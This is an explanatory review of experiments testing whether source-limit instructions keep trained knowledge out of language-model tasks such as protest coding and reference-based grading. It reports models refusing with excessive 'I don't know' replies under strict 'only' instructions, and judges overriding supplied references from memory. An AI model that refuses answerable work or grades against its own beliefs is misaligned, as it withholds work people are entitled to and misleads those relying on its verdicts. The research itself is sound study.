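# Whether a role definition and a "use only these sources" instruction can keep a language model's outside knowledge out of a task

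## What a role definition and a source limit ask of a model

People who use large language models for specialist work often give them both a role definition and a source limit. The role definition tells the model what role to take, such as an expert coder of political events or a company's data protection officer. The source limit tells it to use only the supplied sources, meaning the documents, definitions, rules or reference answers that the user has put in the prompt. People usually combine the two to exclude outside knowledge, which here means anything relevant to the task that the model learned in training and that the supplied sources do not contain. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters.

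Take a political scientist who wants to count protests in several thousand news reports. She has a codebook, a written list of categories with a definition of each, and for every report she sends a model a prompt like this one:

> You are an expert coder of political events. Label the news report below PROTEST, NOT PROTEST or INDETERMINATE. Use only the definition given here and the text of the report, and no other knowledge. Definition: a protest is a public gathering of at least ten people who make a demand of a government, company or other institution. Strikes by workers do not count. Answer INDETERMINATE if the report lacks a fact that the definition requires.

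The opening sentence is the role definition, and the sentence that begins "Use only" is the source limit.

She has good reason to want the limit, because her definition is narrower than the everyday word and researchers disagree about what the word covers. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAMEO, a widely used scheme for coding political events, counts labour strikes as protests, while the Crowd Counting Consortium's revised 2024 definition excludes them. Such choices can change a study's conclusions. In a 2004 analysis cited in the same paper, Sambanis ran one model of civil war onset with twelve definitions of civil war. Each definition gave a different list of wars, and the apparent importance of terrain, oil and ethnic diversity varied with the definition. Yet according to Mamaev and colleagues,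 researchers usually put a definition in the prompt and report the model's labels as the result of applying it, and few check whether the model did apply it.

Users have other reasons to keep outside knowledge out of a task. A tax office whose rules changed last year does not want answers based on the old rules, which probably fill far more of the training text. An auditor who asks why the model counted a report as a protest needs the clause in the definition and the sentence in the report that justify the label, rather than a general impression. Some tests are also fair only without outside knowledge. A teacher who uses a model to grade against a reference answer wants it to apply the same standard to every pupil. A forecast of a past election does not test the model's ability to forecast if the result was in its training text.

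### How the instruction reaches the model

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text. What the model has learned about strikes, unions and particular demonstrations is spread across these weights, which don't change when the political scientist sends her prompt. *Prompt design strategies*, Google's general guide for users of its Gemini models, gives a simple two-stage account of what happens next. First, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In Google's example, after "The dog jumped over the", "fence" has a probability of 0.77 and "ledge" 0.12. Then a decoding step picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities.

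For the protest task, the model computes

$$p_\theta(y_t \mid I, D, R, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $I$ for the instructions, $D$ for the definition, $R$ for the news report, and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer already written. The source limit is part of $I$. It stands to the right of the bar with the rest of the prompt, and it leaves $\theta$ exactly as it was. So the instruction is not a switch that closes off the weights. It is more text for those same weights to process, and it works to the extent that training has made compliant answers more probable after text of that kind. Developers do train for this. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to a 2025 model, the company describes training the model to follow instructions more closely and more literally than its predecessors.

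A source limit will probably reduce errors without eliminating them. Suppose the model would label a nurses' strike PROTEST with probability 0.40 without the limit and 0.05 with it. The instruction prevents most of the errors, but about one run in twenty still comes out wrong. Always taking the most probable label would fix this report, but not one where PROTEST remains the most probable label despite the instruction. Users also can't always make that choice. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends leaving temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at its default of 1.0, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit the setting.

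### Override, addition and silent influence

Leakage is outside knowledge that gets into the result despite the source limit. It takes three forms, and each can occur in the protest task.

An override is an answer from outside knowledge that contradicts the supplied source. Suppose the supplied definition of a protest excludes strikes, and a report describes forty nurses picketing a hospital in a strike over pay. The model overrides the definition if it answers PROTEST, as many people would without seeing the definition.

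In an addition, the model supplies claims that the source does not contain. Suppose a report says that residents gathered outside the town hall to demand that the council drop a planned incinerator, but gives no indication of how many came. The right label is INDETERMINATE. The model answers PROTEST and explains that about three hundred people attended. That figure may come from other coverage of the same evening, or it may just be typical of such stories. Even if it is correct, it is leakage because the report does not contain it.

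Silent influence, where outside knowledge shifts a rating, label or forecast but the answer never mentions it, is harder to see. For example, a report might say that fifteen members of Extinction Rebellion, the climate group, stood in silence outside a bank for an hour. Whether they made a demand is debatable. The model answers PROTEST and justifies the label entirely from the definition and the report. The political scientist then replaces the group's name with an invented one, changes nothing else, and consistently gets NOT PROTEST. The model's knowledge of Extinction Rebellion changed the label, though neither justification mentions that knowledge.

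A user who knows the definition can spot an override in a single answer, and can find an addition by checking each claim against the report. Detecting silent influence requires comparing answers to prompts that differ in only one way, as in the swap of names. Mamaev and colleagues make this kind of comparison by having models label the same texts under competing definitions, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

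### Why nobody can follow the limit to the letter

A model cannot literally obey "use only these sources", because it needs outside knowledge to interpret them. In an example from Google's general guide, a user asks about a router whose light is "yellow and blinking slowly", supplies a troubleshooting text, and tells the model to respond with only that text. The relevant entry reads "Slowly pulsing yellow". The model returns the right advice, which it can do only because it learned elsewhere that a slow blink and a slow pulse are the same thing. The protest coder's task requires much more outside knowledge, such as that "dozens" means more than ten, that a walkout over pay is a strike, and that a hospital is an institution.

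Professional tasks can depend even more heavily on outside knowledge. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for users of its Claude models, includes a sample prompt that assigns the model the role of a data protection officer reviewing a privacy policy for compliance with European and Californian law. The model must first extract quotations from the policy and then base its analysis only on them. The prompt includes the policy but not the laws, so a model that used only the quotations would have no standard to judge them by. The sensible reading is that facts about the policy must come from the policy, while knowledge of the law may come from training, but the model has to infer this.

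The strictest wording in the developers' guides is a sample in Google's Gemini 3 guide. It calls the model a "strictly grounded assistant" (an answer is grounded if the supplied sources support each of its claims) and forbids it to use its own knowledge, common sense or any inference. If the exact answer is not in the text, the model must reply that the information is not available. This may suit a lookup task, such as finding a date in a contract. In the protest task, however, a fully obedient model would have to return "not available" for every report, since no newspaper writes that an event meets a political scientist's definition. On the same page, Google warns that a blanket "do not infer" can stop the model from doing basic arithmetic and logic, or from combining facts from different parts of a document. Google suggests instead telling the model to calculate and deduce strictly from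 the supplied text and to bring in no external information. That is clearly better advice for judgement tasks, though it leaves open what counts as external.

Overly strict source limits can lower a model's accuracy. *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three instructions for using the same documents: use only the documents, use the documents first and memory as a fallback, or use memory first and the documents when unsure. The study tested two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both now old. In one condition, a supplied document contained the relevant fact and agreed with the model's memory. On a standard set of multi-step reasoning questions, the "only" instruction still lowered accuracy by up to 12.1% for the smaller Qwen model and up to 4.1% for the smaller Llama model. The researchers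 then sampled questions that a model got wrong under the "only" instruction and right under the others. Between 52% and 98% of these errors were the reply "I don't know", depending on the model and the question set. Wu and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution. It could also be that some of the questions needed a step of background knowledge, and that the models followed the instruction literally.

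So the user has to decide which knowledge the limit bars. For the protest task, a workable rule might allow ordinary English, arithmetic and everyday facts, and bar other definitions of protest and anything about the event or its organisers that the report does not state. Some cases would still be hard to classify. If a report says that "UNISON members picketed the depot" and never uses the word "strike", a coder has to know that UNISON is a British trade union to suspect that the exclusion applies. Careful people could disagree about whether that is everyday knowledge or a fact about the organisers, and until the political scientist decides, she cannot say whether a model that used it broke the limit.

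The role definition complicates the decision. An expert coder of political events knows several rival definitions of protest and has read about many demonstrations, but the prompt asks for the expert's skill without most of that knowledge. When a role conflicts with an instruction, a model may follow the role. Google cautions that Gemini 3 sometimes ignores instructions in order to maintain an assigned persona.

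### What the developers recommend

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published wording for source limits, and they agree that the prompt should explicitly name the supplied documents as the only permitted source and tell the model how to respond when they are insufficient. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI proposes a fixed refusal that the model must give even if the user insists on an answer. It also offers a looser alternative that lets the model add basic knowledge when it is confident, explaining that some tasks need such knowledge to connect concepts. Anthropic lists "external knowledge restriction" among several techniques and gives it a single sentence. Its guide says more about related measures: allowing the model to say "I don't know", having it extract word-for-word quotations before it analyses a long document, and having it check its draft for a quotation to support each claim and withdraw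 any claim without one.

Google and OpenAI give conflicting advice on where to put the limit. Google recommends putting prohibitions at the very end of a complex request, because Gemini 3 may drop them if they come too early. OpenAI found that, with long documents, GPT-4.1 did best when instructions came both before and after the documents, and that a single set worked better before them than after. The best placement evidently depends on the model, so a prompt that works on one model may not work on another.

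OpenAI's later guides rely less on flat prohibition. *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to keep words such as "never" and "only" for rules that have no exceptions. For grounded answers, it advises them to specify what needs support, how much evidence is enough, and what to do when evidence is missing. Missing evidence should not automatically become a factual "no". In the protest task, this means that a report that doesn't mention crowd size should not automatically be labeled NOT PROTEST. *Citation Formatting* assigns part of the work to the developer, who defines which passages the model may cite and checks the citations before a reader sees them. The prompting advice for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model family as of early December 2026, covers writing style, task completion, code and interface design, but includes no wording for a source limit.

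None of the three companies promises that a source limit will hold. OpenAI comes closest in its GPT-4.1 guide, which says that one firm, unequivocal sentence is "almost always sufficient" to correct unwanted behaviour. But that claim is about instructions in general, and OpenAI then advises readers to build tests for their own use case. It reports measured gains for its advice on coding agents but none for its source-limit wordings. Google concedes that Gemini 3 "may revert to its training data" when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by describing a world in which crabs are fictional. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* ends by warning that its techniques significantly reduce hallucinations but "don't eliminate them entirely".

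Even that modest assurance covers less than the political scientist needs. Anthropic defines hallucination as text that is factually wrong or inconsistent with the supplied material. A correct crowd figure from another newspaper is neither, and a label influenced by a famous name may contain no false statement. Error rates for document tools tend to miss these cases too when they count only false or unsupported claims.

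Experiments therefore have to test both whether the instruction reduces leakage and whether it eliminates it. Researchers can measure a reduction by running the same task with and without the instruction. To show that no leakage remains, they need some way to know what the model would have answered if it had never learned the barred facts.

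## Experiments in which the source contradicts what the model learned

In a conflict test, researchers alter a source so that it contradicts a fact the model has learned, then check which of the two the model's answer follows. This is easier than deleting the fact from the model to see how it would answer without it. Much of the evidence on limiting models to given sources comes from conflict tests, because they make it easy to count how often learned knowledge overrides the source.

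### How a conflict test works

The researcher first asks a question without any source, to get the model's answer from memory. Asked who meets people at the gates of heaven, the model will probably answer "Saint Peter". She then takes a passage that contains this answer and replaces the name with "Mary Quant", a British fashion designer. She gives the model the altered passage, tells it to answer from the passage, and asks again. "Mary Quant" counts as a text answer, "Saint Peter" as a memory answer, and anything else as neither.

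The memorisation ratio is the share of memory answers among those that followed either memory or the text:

$$M = \frac{n_{\text{memory}}}{n_{\text{memory}} + n_{\text{text}}}$$

Suppose the researcher tests a model on 100 altered passages and gets 18 memory answers, 72 text answers and 10 that are neither. The ratio is 18 / (18 + 72) = 0.20. A model that always followed the text would score 0.

The ratio can mislead because it leaves out the "neither" answers. A second model that gives 4 memory answers, 16 text answers and 80 replies of "I don't know" also scores 0.20, although it is nearly useless for the task. A ratio from a single prompt also measures only how often the model still answers from memory despite the source limit. It doesn't show how many memory answers the limit prevented, and few of the studies below repeat the test with the limit removed or reworded.

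### The early results

The Mary Quant passage comes from a 2021 paper by Longpre and colleagues, who created conflicts by swapping names in this way. They found that models relied heavily on memory. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024), models kept their original answer in up to 20% of cases on one set of questions and up to 75% on another, which used news articles. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues looked for prompts that would keep a model closer to the text. One of their methods presents the passage as a narrator's statement and asks for the narrator's opinion, so that the question is no longer about the world.

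Results looked different by 2024. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. The researchers altered the answer in each source by varying amounts. A dose might be anything from a tenth to ten times the true figure, and Miami might become Fort Lauderdale, the invented "Marisole" or the absurd "Miameme". They used a standard prompt for answering from documents. They wanted to know whether models could tell which side was right, so they counted adopting a false source as an error, but the same counts also show which side the models followed. The first four columns of figures below cover cases where the model's memory was right and the source was false. The last column covers the reverse.

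| Model | Memory answers (%) | Text answers (%) | Neither (%) | Ratio, false source | Ratio, true source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

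GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 have almost the same ratio with false sources, but Llama 3 gave nearly twice as many answers that matched neither the source nor its own original answer. The contrast between the last two columns is larger, with every model keeping its own answer far more often when that answer was right.

The models were less likely to follow the source when the altered answer was further from their own and when they were more confident in their own answer. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its answer when it had no source. In the subject area with the steepest relationship, a rise of ten percentage points in that probability went with a fall of 4.5 points in the rate of following the source. If this holds when the model is told to use only certain sources, it is most likely to override those that differ sharply from what it has learned well.

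### Longer answers

A short factual question leaves little room for additions, so Tao and four co-authors (2024) studied open-ended answers and measured how much of each came from the supplied text and how much from elsewhere. *Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025) extended that work from English to Spanish and Danish with a method called CoPE (Context and Parametric Evaluation).

The researchers split Wikipedia articles into 15,000 "atomic" sentences, each stating one fact. They gave six models up to 50 of these sentences on a topic and asked: "With this information, tell me about [Topic]". They then split the answers into atomic sentences too, and used a small language model trained to recognise when one text follows from another to check whether the source supported each one. The CoPE score is the percentage of sentences in the answer that the source supports.

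In English, most models levelled off at 70 to 75% as the source grew longer. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen 3 235B, reached only about 55%. The unsupported sentences tended to come towards the end of an answer. The prompt did not limit the models to the source, so these additions were not disobedience. The results show how much the models added without such a limit.

For 20 topics the researchers also ran a conflict test, in which they replaced the people and places in the source with others. Support for the English answers fell in all six models, by between 2.5 and 11.3 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest drop, from 76.3% to 65.0%, and in Danish its score fell from 72.7% to 48.8%. GPT-4o's score in Spanish, however, went up. Most of what the models wrote still followed the altered source.

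The score is only a rough measure of outside knowledge. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that an unsupported sentence may be an inference or a mistake rather than a remembered fact. They checked the method on artificial answers whose unsupported sentences came from unrelated topics, and its scores were almost exactly right. A remembered fact about the same topic is probably harder to tell apart from the source.

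### The same conflict under different instructions

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026), the most recent of these studies, has the clearest test of a source limit. The researchers started with questions for which published sources give more than one answer. They asked each model, in several phrasings, whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then prepared a passage supporting the answer the model accepted, a passage supporting the rival answer, and a passage that GPT-4o had rewritten to support a far-fetched answer. They had the models choose among four options instead of answering in free text, partly because the model they had used to mark free-text answers was itself relying on outside knowledge.

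In the condition that matters most here, the prompt described the model as a system that strictly answers from the given context, and told it not to use external knowledge or make assumptions. All six models did worse when the passage contradicted them. For the five openly available models, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
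|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 38.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 55.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |

The sixth model, GPT-5.2, scored about 31 percentage points lower on the implausible passages than on the agreeing ones. OpenAI released it in December 2025, so it is a year old but much newer than the others. Its result suggests that the problem is not limited to small, early models.

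These drops measure override only approximately. When the passage agrees with what the model learned, a model that ignores the passage still answers correctly, so the first column overstates how well every model uses the passage. Some wrong answers on the contradictory passages may also have matched neither the model's memory nor the passage. Poor readability is a less likely explanation for the drops, because when the researchers asked the models only to copy out the sentence that answered the question, contradictory passages did little harm and sometimes led to better scores than agreeing ones.

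Sun and colleagues also gave the models the opposite instruction, to ignore the passage and answer from memory. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with the model's memory, 33.7% when it made a plausible case for the rival answer, and 71.8% when the case was implausible. So telling a model to use only its memory, or only a text in the prompt, does not shut out the other source.

For the third column of figures, the researchers had a model rewrite the plausible passages to explain why the rival answer was right. Under the source limit, these explanations raised the scores of four of the five open models, bringing Qwen 2.5 14B almost to its score with agreeing passages. The explanations had just as strong an effect when models were supposed to ignore the passage. Under the memory-only instruction, Qwen 2.5 14B's score fell from 25.7% to 4.1%.

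Explained passages are longer, so the researchers also repeated the plain passage until it was about the same length. Under the source limit, repetition worked about as well as the explanations, and sometimes better. It also hurt performance less when the task called for memory. Repetition is easy to try, since pasting a definition twice takes less work than writing a case for it. However, in tasks that required the model to report both the passage's answer and its own, the remaining errors tended towards whichever answer the text repeated more often.

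### What the wording of the source limit changes

Only some of these studies varied the instruction while keeping the task the same. In the simplest comparison, Tao and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 90B the same 50-sentence sources with different prompts. One prompt, the source limit, told the model to use only the provided contexts and to avoid introducing anything not found in them. Another asked for a balanced answer that drew on every part of the source, and a third combined the two. The table gives the percentage of each answer that the source supported.

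| Prompt | English | Spanish | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source limit | 70.5 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Source limit | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| Request for balance | 61.5 | 70.2 | 64.0 |
| Source limit and request for balance | 78.7 | 79.0 | 77.5 |

The source limit removed roughly a fifth of the unsupported material in English and Spanish and about a quarter in Danish, but nearly a quarter of each answer was still unsupported. The combined prompt did best in all three languages, even though the request for balance alone made results worse or had no effect. Perhaps a model that has to cover the whole source has less room for other material, but only if it has also been told to stay within the source. The combined prompt also raised the supported share of summaries from 83.2% to 90.5% for meeting transcripts and from 77.4% to 83.1% for collections of tweets.

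Wu and colleagues, whose 2025 comparison of three instructions showed that "only" can lower accuracy when source and memory agree, also tested sources that conflict with memory. Both the "only" instruction and the "documents first" instruction told the model to use relevant information in the documents even if it was incorrect. If the documents were irrelevant, the model was supposed to reply "I don't know" under the "only" instruction and fall back on memory under "documents first". Documents that conflict with memory are still relevant, so the right answer is the same under both instructions, and comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the word "only".

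The effect of the "only" instruction depended on the model family. On a set of multi-step questions, it raised accuracy by nearly 20% in the Qwen 2.5 models, compared with the two looser instructions, and lowered it by up to 10.2% in the Llama 3.1 models. The researchers credited an answer only if the model also got the same question right with an agreeing source, so extra refusals there would lower the conflict score too. This probably doesn't explain the difference between the families, because the Qwen models lost more accuracy than the Llama models with agreeing sources and still gained in the conflict test. The researchers confirmed that the models knew the original facts for a separate set of questions, generated with GPT-4o-mini, but not for this set, so it is uncertain how many of these questions involved a true conflict.

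Telling a model what to reply when the answer is missing seems to help, though it was far from reliable on the older models. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, told models to extract the answer from the supplied documents and to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained it. Without the NO-RES sentence, both the raw and chat-trained versions of Llama 2 7B more often gave correct answers that were not in the documents and so presumably came from memory. Even with it, the chat version replied NO-RES in only 30.2% of the cases where its single document lacked the answer, and it did so less often as the number of documents grew. Wu and colleagues saw a similar decline in Llama 3.1, whose accuracy with irrelevant documents under the "only" instruction fell by up to 60.1% as they added more of them, though Qwen 2.5 hardly declined.

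There is little evidence that forceful wording helps. Sun and colleagues tested a weak instruction ("Try to answer based on"), a neutral one ("Answer the question based only on") and a strong one ("You MUST strictly and exclusively use") on two small models. Switching from the neutral to the strong wording raised Mistral 7B's average score across all tasks from 46.5 to 49.5 but cut OLMo 2 7B's from 44.5 to 30.8. The paper also reports Mistral's scores for each task. When Mistral had to answer from a passage that plausibly contradicted what it had learned, it scored 53.9% with the strong wording, 57.5% with the neutral wording and 57.8% with the weak wording.

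These figures need caution because Mistral did better with contradictory passages than with agreeing ones in this side experiment, the reverse of its main result. Its scores for passage-only questions also don't fit Sun and colleagues' statement that the pattern of their main findings holds at every strength. The comparison gives no reason to put a source limit in capitals, but it is too unstable to prove that doing so is harmful.

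### "Use only this" or "do not use your knowledge"

Prompt writers often advise stating a limit positively, as in "use only the definition below", rather than as a ban, such as "do not use your own knowledge". The advice is plausible because the model can quote the text it is told to use, whereas the knowledge it is told to avoid has no clear boundary.

None of the experiments in this section tests that advice. Sun and colleagues put both forms in the same prompt, and so do Tao and colleagues, who combine "use only" with an order to avoid additional information. Wu and colleagues vary what the model may fall back on, and Cuconasu and colleagues vary the rule for missing answers. Kortukov and colleagues tried 30 wordings and found that accuracy varied significantly with the phrasing, but all 30 were positive, such as "using the context" or "by copying verbatim from the context".

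A fair comparison would test four versions of one prompt: with neither sentence, with only the positive one, with only the ban, and with both. The rest of the prompt, including the rule for missing answers, would stay the same. The Llama and Qwen results suggest that the best version might differ between models. Until someone tests the model in question this way, the positive form is a sensible default, though it has no measured advantage.

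### Real documents produce fewer overrides

Most of the conflicts described so far are artificial, and a model is arguably right to reject a source that places Mary Quant at the gates of heaven. Kortukov and colleagues tested what happens when the document is genuine and the model is wrong, as when an organisation supplies documents to correct or update a model's answers. They asked models questions from six public collections without supplying a source, and kept only the wrong answers that a real document contradicted. For example, one model answered that the inventor Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but according to the document it was cholera. The researchers then supplied the document and asked again.

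The three main models, all openly available, repeated their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. On average, Llama 2 7B answered from memory in 1.6% of cases and correctly from the text in 77.0%, a memorisation ratio of 0.02. The remaining answers were scored as wrong in some other way. When the researchers inspected 100 such answers from another model, Mixtral 8x7B, 42 were wrong only in format and 23 were correct.

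This is strong evidence against treating the early results as a general rate of override. It agrees with the last column of the *ClashEval* table, where ratios also stayed below 0.1 when the source was right. The prompts only told the model to answer from the context and did not forbid outside knowledge, although the researchers had picked the most accurate of their 30 wordings for each collection.

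Scoring may explain part of the difference. Kortukov and colleagues used a trained model to recognise equivalent answers, such as "three" and "3". When they reran one model with exact matching and without filtering out false conflicts, the apparent rate of repeated wrong answers rose to between 2.1% and 9.2%, still far below the 75% from 2021.

Many of the remaining failures occurred when the model's wrong answer also appeared somewhere in the document. For example, one question asked for the main performer at the 2016 Super Bowl halftime show. The document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, but the model still answered Beyoncé. To test whether such mentions contributed to the failures, the researchers added the model's wrong answer after each document under the label "Unrelated text". For Llama 2 7B, this raised the rate of repeated wrong answers from 1.4% to 12.5% on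 one collection and from 0.4% to 12.0% on another. Real reports and contracts often mention several people, dates or sums, so an answer the model remembers from training may also appear in the source and seem to have come from there.

Unlike the artificial tests, the study used genuine documents, and the learned answers they contradicted were wrong. The second difference may matter as much as the first, because a model is probably less confident in a wrong answer, and *ClashEval* found that models are more likely to adopt a document's answer when they are less confident in their own.

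The political scientist's report may be genuine, but she deliberately defines a protest differently from the everyday meaning, which the model has presumably seen many times. In that respect, her task is more like the artificial tests than the Tesla question. The tax office with new rules falls between the two. Its source is genuine, but the old rule was correct for years and the model may have learned it well.

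### What a conflict test cannot detect

A conflict test can detect override only when the supplied source and what the model learned lead to different answers. Suppose two hundred people march to a parliament to demand a new climate law. This is a protest under both the political scientist's definition and everyday usage. If the model answers PROTEST, we can't tell from the label whether it applied the definition or relied on a general impression of what protests look like.

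CoPE has the same limitation. It counts a sentence as supported if the source contains the fact, even if the model would have written the same sentence without the source. Kortukov and colleagues excluded every question that the model already answered correctly, so their low rates don't cover those questions either.

The political scientist could test her definition with reports of strikes, since that is where it differs from ordinary usage. A memorisation ratio of zero would show that the model excludes strikes as her definition requires, but not that it used the definition for the marches and rallies in the rest of her data, or that a famous group's name had no effect on a borderline case.

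## Experiments on grading against a supplied reference answer

In a grading task, a model, which researchers call a judge, receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer from another source, and marks the candidate right or wrong. The judge is supposed to treat the reference as authoritative, so it should mark a candidate that agrees with the reference as right, even if it would have answered differently itself. The only outside knowledge it needs is what helps it compare wordings, such as knowing that "ten" and "10" are the same number.

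Suppose a tax office uses a language model to grade a staff test on a registration threshold that has just risen from 85,000 to 90,000. The reference answer is 90,000, but the model learned 85,000 in training. It might mark the new figure wrong or give credit for the old one. Many grading prompts ask for a single letter as the verdict, so the output doesn't show when the model has relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. Someone has to compare the verdict with the reference to notice.

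### How the swapped-reference experiment works

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) turned this task into a conflict test in *Judging Against the Reference*. They took 1,000 questions from each of three public collections: NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science). They added 452 from FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers go out of date.

They then replaced each reference with a false one. In a random swap, the new reference is the answer to another question in the collection, matched only by type, so a person replaces a person and a number replaces a number. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that someone might give. For the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the true answer is Gianluigi Buffon, the random swap is Joyce John II, who was not a footballer, and the plausible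 swap is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

For every reference, true or false, the researchers generated a sentence that gives it as the answer. Each question then yields four grading tasks:

| Reference | Candidate names | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Right |
| Buffon | Lehmann | Wrong |
| Lehmann | Lehmann | Right |
| Lehmann | Buffon | Wrong |

These are very easy tasks. A program that searched the candidate sentence for the reference would probably get most of them right. The main measure is the difference between a judge's accuracy with original references and its accuracy with swapped ones:

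$$\text{gap} = \text{ACC}_{\text{original}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{swapped}}$$

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. A judge that ignores the reference and grades from memory scores 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones, because it rejects Lehmann and accepts Buffon. A judge can also score 50% with the swapped references without guessing. If it accepts only candidates that are true *and* match the reference, it rejects both names and gets half its verdicts right. If it accepts any candidate that is true *or* matches the reference, it also gets half right, because it accepts both names.

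### What thirteen judges did

Lee and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models as judges. The standard prompt, a widely used grading template from OpenAI, explains what counts as agreement with the reference but does not forbid outside knowledge. The table shows nine of the judges on SciQ with random swaps, where the failures were worst. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns split the swapped-reference score into two halves.

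| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching answer marked right | True answer marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 18.3 | 91.2 |
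| Qwen 3 4B, thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |

(The last two figures for Qwen 3 30B with thinking average 84.5 rather than 85.2, a small inconsistency in the paper.)

GPT-4o comes close to the "and" judge. It usually rejected the true answer when it did not match the swapped reference, but it also rejected 86% of the candidates that did match. The small Qwen 3 model with thinking, which was trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, behaves more like the "or" judge. Its overall score is only a little higher than GPT-4o's, but in the tax office GPT-4o would tend to fail the employee who knows the new threshold, while the small Qwen model would tend to pass the one who doesn't. Qwen 2.5 72B comes closest to grading from memory.

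With random swaps, GPT-4o's gap was largest on SciQ, at 48.7 percentage points, compared with 37.3 on NQ-Open, 32.8 on FreshQA and 27.1 on PopQA. Its gaps were much smaller with plausible swaps, between 8.4 and 22.0 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that PopQA is easier because a "who" question still makes sense with another name in the reference, and that SciQ is harder because it asks about stable scientific facts that models know well.

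### How far the judge's own knowledge explains the gap

To check that outside knowledge was the cause, Lee and colleagues collected questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the gap then almost disappeared. They conclude that the judges can carry out the grading procedure but fail when the reference contradicts their outside knowledge.

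The result doesn't fully fit that explanation. In these cases the original reference contradicts the judge, so a judge that always preferred its own belief would do worse with the original reference than with the swapped one, and its gap would be far below zero. A gap near zero suggests that the judges followed a genuine reference that contradicted them about as well as a swapped one that matched their own answer. Perhaps they recognised the right answer once they saw it, or had only been guessing. Kortukov and colleagues similarly found that models readily accepted genuine documents in place of their own wrong answers. Some of the disagreements were also slight. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism".

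So disagreement alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a judge override the reference. The judge probably also has to be confident, or the reference has to seem strange. Two further comparisons fit this explanation. Gaps were larger when the false reference was a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, than when it was an obscure one. They were smaller on questions whose answers change quickly, where a judge has less reason to be confident in what it learned.

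Judges do use supplied information when they have little knowledge of their own on the subject. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had 13 judges mark user requests as safe or unsafe. Some requests contained slang or events from after July 2024, close to the end of the judges' training data. A short explanation of the new term raised the judges' average F1 score, which penalises both missed unsafe requests and false alarms, by 0.06. Explanations of regional terms in other languages gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges' own knowledge already covered them.

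### Stricter instructions and step-by-step reasoning

Lee and colleagues also compared prompts for GPT-4o, including one that adds a source limit to the standard template. The added text states that the reference may differ from the judge's own knowledge, and instructs the judge to rely only on the reference and the question and not to override the reference with outside knowledge or personal beliefs. Because the rest of the template is unchanged, the comparison isolates the effect of the added text. The table gives the gap in percentage points under each prompt.

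| Questions and swap | Standard | Source limit | Examples of correct grading | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, random | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
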